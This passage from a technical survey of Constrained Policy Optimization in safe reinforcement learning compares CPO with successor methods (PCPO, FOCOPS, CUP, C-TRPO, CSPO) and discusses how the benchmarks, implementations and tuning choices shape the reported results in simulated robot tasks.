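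Tuning doesn't seem to explain FOCOPS's lead over CPO. Zhang and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by a search, but other values reduced FOCOPS's reward by only 7.4% on average, and its smallest lead was about 10%. They thank Achiam for commenting on a draft and for publishing his implementation of CPO.

Constrained update projection (CUP) combines PCPO's two steps with first-order training. Long Yang, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization*, first increase the surrogate reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the old policy. They then look for the nearest policy that satisfies

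$$\text{surrogate cost} + \beta\sqrt{\text{average KL divergence from } \pi_k} \;\le\; d.$$

The second term is a safety margin that grows with the size of the step. It has the same form as the penalty in CPO's theory that Achiam and colleagues replaced with a trust region, but here $\beta$ is tunable instead of a worst-case constant. CUP also carries its multiplier over from one update to the next.

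The main theoretical addition concerns generalized advantage estimation (GAE), a standard way to estimate advantages from data. A second network $V$ predicts the future reward from each state. The one-step error $e_t = r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$ measures how much better a step turned out than $V$ predicted. GAE adds up this error and the later ones with shrinking weights:

$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l=0}^{\infty}(\gamma\kappa)^l\, e_{t+l}.$$

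At $\kappa=0$ the estimate uses only one step, so it has little noise, but any mistakes in $V$ bias it. At $\kappa=1$ it uses all later steps, which removes that bias but adds the randomness of every later action. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\kappa=0.95$, the error ten steps ahead has a weight of 0.54. The same formula estimates cost advantages.

Long Yang and colleagues prove a version of CPO's bound for GAE, which becomes CPO's own bound at $\kappa=0$. For any larger $\kappa$, the error term grows with the number of possible states. Simulated robots have continuous states, so the bound guarantees nothing in the robot tasks used to test CUP. In the first version of the paper, *CUP* (February 2022), the bound was tighter than CPO's by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 100 at $\gamma=0.99$, and the team offered this as a partial explanation of CUP's good results. The later version drops the claim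 but keeps the same robot scores, so something else must explain them.

CUP stayed within the cost limit on all five robot tasks, with ten seeds each, and earned more reward than CPO on all of them. CPO exceeded the limit on three. On the speed-limited ant, where the limit was 103, CUP earned a reward of 1,744 at a cost of 99, and CPO earned 1,030 at a cost of 121. PCPO did far worse than in its inventors' own tests, exceeding the limit on four tasks and earning only 91 on the ant at a cost of 175.

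### Building the limit into the trust region

The cost limit doesn't affect a CPO step unless the step would cross it. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, argue that this makes CPO oscillate around the limit, because it approaches the limit directly and then relies on noisy cost estimates near it. Their method, C-TRPO, keeps the surrogates but adds a barrier to the KL divergence. The barrier makes the distance to a policy infinite if its predicted cost exceeds the limit, so every trust region contains only policies estimated to be safe.

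In the quadratic approximation, the barrier changes the matrix $H$ to

$$H_C = H+\frac{\beta}{d-J_C(\pi_k)}\,bb^\top.$$

The program then takes a TRPO step with $H_C$. The smaller the slack, the more the added term shortens movement in directions that raise cost. In the two-parameter example, with a slack of 0.05 and $\beta=1$, the step is about (0.009, 0.195). It uses less than a fifth of the slack, while CPO uses all of it. The predicted gain in reward is 0.205, compared with 0.244 for CPO. The barrier also changes the step further from the limit. With a slack of 0.5, CPO would take the plain TRPO step to (0.141, 0.141), but C-TRPO would go to (0.058, 0.173). As $\beta$ approaches zero, the trust-region problem becomes CPO's.

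With exact costs, C-TRPO would never leave the safe set once inside it. In practice it has to estimate the costs, so violations still happen. It then recovers as CPO does, but resumes optimizing reward only once the cost is at most 80% of the limit, or 20 for a limit of 25.

Milosevic and colleagues compared C-TRPO with nine other methods on eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym, using five seeds each. They measured cost regret, the total amount by which cost exceeded the limit across all updates. This suits CPO's original aim better than a final score does, because a safe policy late in training can't cancel out an earlier violation. C-TRPO had a lower cost regret than the other methods with high reward. On their aggregate measure, its final cost was within the limit, while CPO's exceeded it. P3O, a penalty method, had a lower regret than C-TRPO but also a lower reward.

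They also tested the two changes separately. Giving CPO the 80% recovery rule made it safer, which supports the idea that CPO needs a margin. But C-TRPO without the rule still had lower regret than CPO with it, so the barrier helped too. Testing the changes separately gives stronger evidence about what caused an improvement than comparing two whole algorithms. In another test on the ant, adding noise to C-TRPO's cost predictions increased its regret, because the safety of its trust regions depends on the accuracy of those predictions.

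### Correcting for the slope of the cost

Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, start from a Lagrangian version of PPO. They keep a CPO-style surrogate for cost and try to fix the lag in the multiplier. While the surrogate cost exceeds the limit by $c$, their method uses

$$\nu_{\text{eff}}=\nu+\alpha\,\frac{c}{\|b\|^2}.$$

The added term works like the proportional term in the PID method of Stooke and colleagues, except that its strength depends on how steeply cost changes with the parameters. If the policy is 0.1 over the limit and $b=(1,0)$, the shortest way back is to lower the first parameter by 0.1. If $b=(2,0)$, lowering it by 0.05 is enough. CSPO's target is a fraction $\alpha$ of this distance, so its correction is smaller where the cost is steep and a large correction could overshoot.

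CSPO stayed within the limit of 25 on all nine Safety Gymnasium tasks tested, with five seeds each. On the task where a point robot has to reach a goal, it recovered from violations in 3.1 epochs on average, compared with 7.1 for PPO-Lagrangian. The detailed recovery results cover six first-order methods but not CPO, which has its own recovery step.

Belouadah and colleagues also provide a newer comparison of CPO with PCPO and C-TRPO, the two second-order methods meant to improve on it. PCPO earned less reward than CPO on several tasks, including the ant task, where it scored 1,729 against CPO's 3,056. CPO earned more reward than C-TRPO on at least seven of the nine tasks, including all four navigation tasks. C-TRPO wasn't consistently safer. Its final costs exceeded the limit on three of the navigation tasks, at 28.3, 28.9 and 34.8. CPO's costs on the same three were lower, at 27.4, 25.0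 and 33.3.

This result and the one from Milosevic and colleagues may both be right. Their final-cost score combines all eight tasks, so low costs on some can hide violations on others. In the newer comparison, C-TRPO stayed well below the limit on most of the locomotion tasks. Cost regret doesn't hide violations this way, but the newer comparison doesn't report it for C-TRPO.

### Limiting the chance of a high cost

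All five methods limit expected cost, so a policy could pass any of these tests and still have rare disasters. Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization, the January 2026 method of Tangri and Calliess, instead restricts the probability of exceeding the limit. If $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the total cost and $p$ is the highest acceptable probability, its condition is

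$$\mu+\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}\;\le\; d.$$

For $p=0.1$ the square root is 3, so with a limit of 25 and a mean cost of 10, the standard deviation may be at most 5. Changing the constraint doesn't by itself fix CPO's errors in estimating costs. The method also requires estimating the variance, which is hard when high-cost episodes are rare.

### Do the comparisons agree?

| Method | Change to CPO | Order | Inventors' result against CPO |
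|---|---|---|---|
| PCPO | Takes a reward step, then projects onto the cost limit | Second | Less violation and comparable or higher reward |
| FOCOPS | Finds the best policy first, then fits the network to it | First | More reward on all 8 tasks, but CPO met every limit |
| CUP | Projects without linearizing, with a margin for step size | First | More reward on all 5 robot tasks, and fewer violations |
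| C-TRPO | Builds the cost limit into the trust region | Second | Lower cost regret with competitive reward |
| CSPO | Uses a Lagrangian penalty scaled to the cost's slope | First | Within all 9 limits, with more reward on at least 6 tasks |

Inventors choose the tasks and know their own method best, so some advantage is likely even if they try to be fair. One check is whether different teams get the same results for CPO. The FOCOPS and CUP experiments share five tasks with almost identical cost limits:

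| Task | Limit | CPO reward, FOCOPS tests | CPO reward, CUP tests | CPO cost, FOCOPS tests | CPO cost, CUP tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 103 | 1,406 | 1,030 | 100.3 | 120.8 |
| Hopper | 83 | 1,167 | 876 | 80.4 | 76.6 |
| Swimmer | 24.5 | 20.3 | 18.8 | 23.9 | 42.1 |
| Humanoid | 20 | 3,953 | 327 | 15.8 | 26.1 |
| Humanoid-Circle | 50 | 671 | 238 | 47.9 | 43.6 |

In the CUP tests, CPO scored lower on every task than it had in the FOCOPS tests, and it exceeded three limits that it had previously met. These differences are too large to be explained by variation between random seeds. On Humanoid, CPO's score in the FOCOPS tests is almost four times CUP's own score of 1,067, so comparing scores across the papers would reverse the ranking of the two methods.

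Neglect of CPO in particular is unlikely to explain the drop, because other methods' scores fell too. On Humanoid, FOCOPS dropped from 4,530 to 543 and TRPO-Lagrangian from 4,062 to 308, so something about the set-up must have differed. The first version of the CUP paper labels this task Humanoid-v0 and the later version Humanoid-v3, with the same scores, so the two teams may have used different versions of the simulated robot. Training length also differed on Humanoid-Circle, at 10 million steps for FOCOPS and 2.5 million for CUP. A ranking within one paper may still hold for that paper's set-up, but the size of the lead is weak evidence about other set-ups.

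The Lagrangian baselines are also uneven. Tsung-Yen Yang and colleagues report one only for the point-mass tasks. The FOCOPS and CUP tests include PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian but not the PID version, while Milosevic and colleagues include all three. In the FOCOPS tests on Humanoid, PPO-Lagrangian scored 471 and TRPO-Lagrangian scored over eight times as much, which suggests that the settings suited one much better than the other.

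Belouadah and colleagues went further by trying four starting values and four learning rates for PPO-Lagrangian's multiplier on representative tasks. They found that PPO-Lagrangian was more sensitive to both than CSPO was. In the main comparison, however, they used one setting for PPO-Lagrangian throughout, but set CSPO's $\alpha$ to 0.85 for locomotion and 0.3 for navigation. Their PID baseline also looks badly tuned. It earned 6.4 on the point robot's goal task, where PPO-Lagrangian earned 21.8. PID control includes the ordinary multiplier rule as a special case, so a well-tuned version should at least come close to that score. There is therefore stronger evidence that these methods beat CPO than that they beat the best available Lagrangian method.

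## Open-source implementations and independent benchmarks

In independent tests, CPO usually stays within its cost limit when the cost depends on a robot's speed, but usually exceeds it when the robot has to steer around obstacles. TRPO-Lagrangian is safer than CPO in most direct comparisons. All of this evidence comes from simulation.

### The code

OpenAI released the training code for its 2019 benchmark as a separate package, safety-starter-agents. SourcePulse's *safety-starter-agents* lists the five algorithms from that benchmark, including CPO, plus experimental versions of one other. The package is designed for simple comparisons rather than the best score for each method, so its PPO omits common additions such as normalized rewards. OpenAI has archived both this package and Safety Gym and expects no further updates.

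Other projects have built on this code. lasgroup's *jax-cpo* ports OpenAI's CPO to JAX, a newer numerical library. *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) drew on Safety Gym and on Spinning Up, a library that Achiam published in 2018. Later programmers may have copied a flaw along with the code, so agreement between benchmarks is weaker evidence than it looks.

The largest library is OmniSafe, with over 30 algorithms. PKU-Alignment, a research team at Peking University, maintains both OmniSafe and Safety-Gymnasium, a rebuilt Safety Gym that uses a newer version of the physics simulator, fixes bugs, and adds tasks with speed limits, cameras and several robots. Work on both has slowed. In May 2026, SourcePulse's *omnisafe* listed the last code change as a year old. Ecosyste.ms' *safety-gymnasium* shows a similar gap, and the team now says it focuses on aligning language models. People still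 use OmniSafe, though. In mid-2026, pepy.tech's *omnisafe* counted 1,239 downloads in 30 days, including automated ones.

### CPO against the Lagrangian methods

OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* gives results for 14 Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with a cost limit of 25 and 10 million training steps. The supplied benchmark script uses five seeds. In six tasks, a robot earns reward for running but incurs a cost for exceeding a speed limit. In the other eight, a point robot or a car must reach goals or press buttons among obstacles.

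*Bullet-Safety-Gym* (Gronauer, 2022) combines four robots with four tasks, including versions of Circle and Gather from the 2017 paper. The cost limit was 25, 10 or 0.2, and training lasted between 3.2 and 96 million steps, with four seeds. Zhao and colleagues ran 45 tasks with a cost limit of zero and two seeds, training for 6 million steps, or 30 million with the most complex robots. Neither benchmark includes PPO-Lagrangian.

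The table gives the return, with the cost in brackets. For Bullet-Safety-Gym, the return is a percentage of what unconstrained TRPO earned.

| Benchmark | Task | Limit | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium | Hopper, speed limit | 25 | 1,714 (13.4) | 962 (14.0) | 1,392 (11.2) |
| Safety-Gymnasium | Walker, speed limit | 25 | 2,075 (21.9) | 2,982 (13.5) | 3,207 (15.0) |
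| Safety-Gymnasium | Car, goals, level 1 | 25 | 25.5 (43.3) | 13.3 (21.7) | 27.0 (26.8) |
| Safety-Gymnasium | Car, buttons, level 1 | 25 | 0.8 (37.9) | 0.3 (55.5) | -0.4 (37.5) |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | Car, Circle | 25 | 34% (24.3) | not run | 76% (22.3) |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | Drone, Run | 25 | 35% (24.0) | not run | 18% (40.0) |
| GUARD | Point, goals | 0 | 25.9 (3.2) | not run | 25.5 (2.5) |
| GUARD | Ant, goals | 0 | 60.2 (8.1) | not run | 35.0 (2.8) |
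| GUARD | Humanoid, goals | 0 | 12.0 (6.1) | not run | 6.1 (7.7) |

CPO stayed within the limit on all six speed-limit tasks, while each of the two Lagrangian methods exceeded it on one. CPO earned the most reward of the three methods on the hopper, and came within about 6% of the highest reward on the ant, half-cheetah and humanoid. On the walker, it earned about a third less than TRPO-Lagrangian.

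CPO exceeded the cost limit on all eight obstacle tasks, with an average cost of 40, compared with 33 for PPO-Lagrangian and 29 for TRPO-Lagrangian. TRPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit on six tasks, but on three of those by less than 2. On four tasks it had both a higher reward and a lower cost than CPO. On the first car-and-buttons task, all three methods exceeded the limit and earned almost no reward, while unconstrained PPO earned 17.5.

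These results repeat the 2019 ranking, but with a smaller gap. On Safety Gym's violation score, which divides a method's excess cost by PPO's, CPO averages about 0.16 on the eight obstacle tasks, while the Lagrangian methods score 0.05 or less. In 2019, CPO scored about 0.35 with the same two robots. The cost limit and training length are the same as in 2019, but the code is new, the team rebuilt the environments, and the eight tasks don't include box pushing, so the cause of CPO's improvement is unclear.

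The difference between the speed and obstacle results is consistent with Achiam's suspicion that CPO's problem lies in its cost estimates. The cost of breaking a speed limit should be easy to predict because it depends only on the robot's own motion, while the cost of hitting an obstacle depends on a layout that changes every episode. The benchmark doesn't test this explanation directly.

In Gronauer's tests, TRPO-Lagrangian beat the other constrained methods on 10 of 16 tasks. It and CPO each kept to the limit on 13 tasks, so its advantage was mostly in reward. The advantage was largest on Circle, where TRPO-Lagrangian earned 1.3 to 2.2 times as much reward as CPO, depending on the robot.

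Results on the four Run tasks support CPO's original design. Costs on these tasks rise past the limit within a few updates, so a slowly changing multiplier should fail. PDO, the Lagrangian baseline from 2017, finished at 3.6 to 5.7 times the limit on three tasks, while CPO finished no more than 5% over it on any. But TRPO-Lagrangian met the limit on three, so a well-tuned Lagrangian method can often control costs too.

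Zhao and colleagues found a clearer trade-off between reward and cost. CPO earned more reward than TRPO-Lagrangian on 43 of 45 tasks but had a higher cost on 39. With the ant, CPO's cost was slightly higher than unconstrained TRPO's. Two seeds are too few to trust the result for any single task, but the pattern across all 45 is hard to attribute to chance.

The limit of zero probably widened this gap. The measured cost can never be below zero, so the Lagrangian multiplier can only grow, and the agent gives up more and more reward for safety. CPO does not accumulate a penalty in this way. Neither method reached zero cost on any task, so this benchmark compares their behavior under an unattainable limit.

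### CPO's successors in shared code

OmniSafe's results can also be compared with those in the PCPO, FOCOPS and CUP papers. PCPO earned less reward than CPO on 13 of the 14 tasks. FOCOPS and CUP each earned more than CPO on six, whereas they had earned more on every task in their original papers. All three exceeded the cost limit on seven of the eight obstacle tasks, and CUP's cost was above 95 on four of them. The library isn't fully independent of CUP, because Jiaming Ji co-wrote the CUP paper and was first author of the Safety-Gymnasium paper. But CUP's poor results on the obstacle tasks don't suggest that the team favored it.

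Gronauer's results for PCPO are better, although still mixed. It earned more reward than CPO on seven tasks and less on nine.

The PID version of TRPO-Lagrangian kept costs lower. Its cost never rose above 30 on the obstacle tasks, and it stayed within the limit on four of them. On the first car-and-goals task, it earned the same reward as CPO, 25.5, at a cost of 28.9 instead of 43.3. Stooke and colleagues had not run this comparison with CPO themselves, and the result supports Achiam's change of direction.

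A much simpler method, which ends the episode as soon as the cost reaches the limit, did better still. The agent loses any reward it could have earned afterwards. Used with TRPO, the method kept the cost within the limit on all 14 tasks and earned more reward than CPO on six of the eight tasks with obstacles. It only makes sense when the robot can stop safely.

### Settings that change the score

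A shared benchmark gives every method the same environments and training budget, and usually much of the same code, but the settings may still suit some methods better than others. Gronauer tried nine combinations of settings for each constrained algorithm and found none that worked well on every task. He warns that results from a single combination can be misleading.

He also found that CPO could meet its limits without cost shaping, which Ray and colleagues had not used either. He attributes this to exploration noise, the randomness added to actions during training. He gradually reduced it to zero, whereas he describes the Safety Gym runs as using constant noise. This explanation is plausible, but his tests also used smaller trust regions and a tuned estimator of cost advantages, and he evaluated the final policies with the noise switched off. He also selected the best of the nine combinations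 using the same runs he reported, which makes every method look somewhat safer than it would in a fresh test.

Several other settings differ between implementations:

- **Trust region.** Zhao and colleagues used $\delta=0.02$ for CPO, and Gronauer used at most 0.001. By the 2017 bound, this raises the worst-case error by a factor of at least 4.5, other things equal.
- **Line search.** Both shrink a rejected step by 20% at a time. Gronauer allowed 25 attempts, enough to reduce the step to about 0.4% of its length. Zhao and colleagues allowed 100, which reduces it to practically nothing.
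- **Discounting.** CPO's theory limits the discounted cost, but benchmarks usually report the plain total per episode. If a total of 25 is spread evenly over 1,000 steps, its discounted value at $\gamma=0.99$ is only about 2.5. A program that compared this value with a limit of 25 would allow ten times too much cost.
- **The Lagrangian baseline.** Gronauer found that Adam, a common optimizer, made TRPO-Lagrangian's costs oscillate more than plain gradient descent did, but reduced PDO's violations. Safe Policy Optimization's *Lagrangian Methods* divides the combined advantage by $1+\nu$, which stops it from growing with the multiplier.

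Neither benchmark varies CPO's line search or recovery step on its own, so the effect of each on the score is unknown. There is better evidence that implementations of the same algorithm can score very differently. OmniSafe's developers compared their unconstrained PPO with versions from two widely used libraries, Tianshou and Stable-Baselines3. On the swimmer task, OmniSafe's version scored 113, Tianshou's 38 and Stable-Baselines3's 274. CPO has more parts than PPO, so its results could easily vary as much.

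*OmniSafe* (2023) describes testing the library's algorithms against the results in the original papers. For CPO, these tests can't show which score is right because the published scores differ widely.

### CPO as a baseline in 2026

Researchers still run CPO to test new methods, as Belouadah and colleagues did for CSPO. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues used it in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) to study robots whose bodies or tasks change during training. In one environment, a simulated cheetah with a speed limit loses a leg and later regains it, with a change every million steps. They tuned each method's settings and used five random seeds.

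The cost measure adds up costs over the whole of training, so it tests safety during training, which CPO was designed for. On the cheetah, the total cost was 496 for CPO, 831 for PPO-Lagrangian and 577 for the PID version, with similar rewards. On a damaged ant, the totals were 886 for CPO, 1,010 for PPO-Lagrangian and 801 for the PID version. CPO was safer than the ordinary Lagrangian method in both tasks, although the cheetah results varied a lot between runs.

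CPO retained less of what it had learned than PPO-Lagrangian did. When the cheetah returned to an earlier condition, CPO's reward fell by 59% of the range over which it had improved, compared with 28% for PPO-Lagrangian. On the ant, the figures were 30% and 0.1%.

In the third environment, a robot arm has to close a faucet, push a button and shut a drawer without tipping a coffee mug. CPO completed the task in 85% of attempts, PPO-Lagrangian in 12% and unconstrained PPO in 89%. CPO's cost was 23% higher than PPO-Lagrangian's and 39% lower than unconstrained PPO's, but costs varied so much between runs that these differences are uncertain. PPO-Lagrangian's lower cost is not much of an advantage, because it mostly failed at the task.

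Safe reinforcement learning papers do not always use CPO as a baseline. *CAPSULE* (Narava, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes CPO as the first policy-gradient method for constrained problems in deep reinforcement learning, but criticizes the amount of computation it requires. The paper compares its own method with PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS instead.

None of these studies reports training or running CPO on a physical robot or vehicle. The traffic tasks for PCPO were also simulated. Gronauer suggests training a policy in simulation and moving it to a real robot only once it is safe, because none of the algorithms he tested avoided violations throughout training. Violations during training would then harm nobody, which removes much of the reason to prefer CPO. The final policy would still have to be safe when the real robot behaves differently from the simulated one, and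 these benchmarks don't test that.
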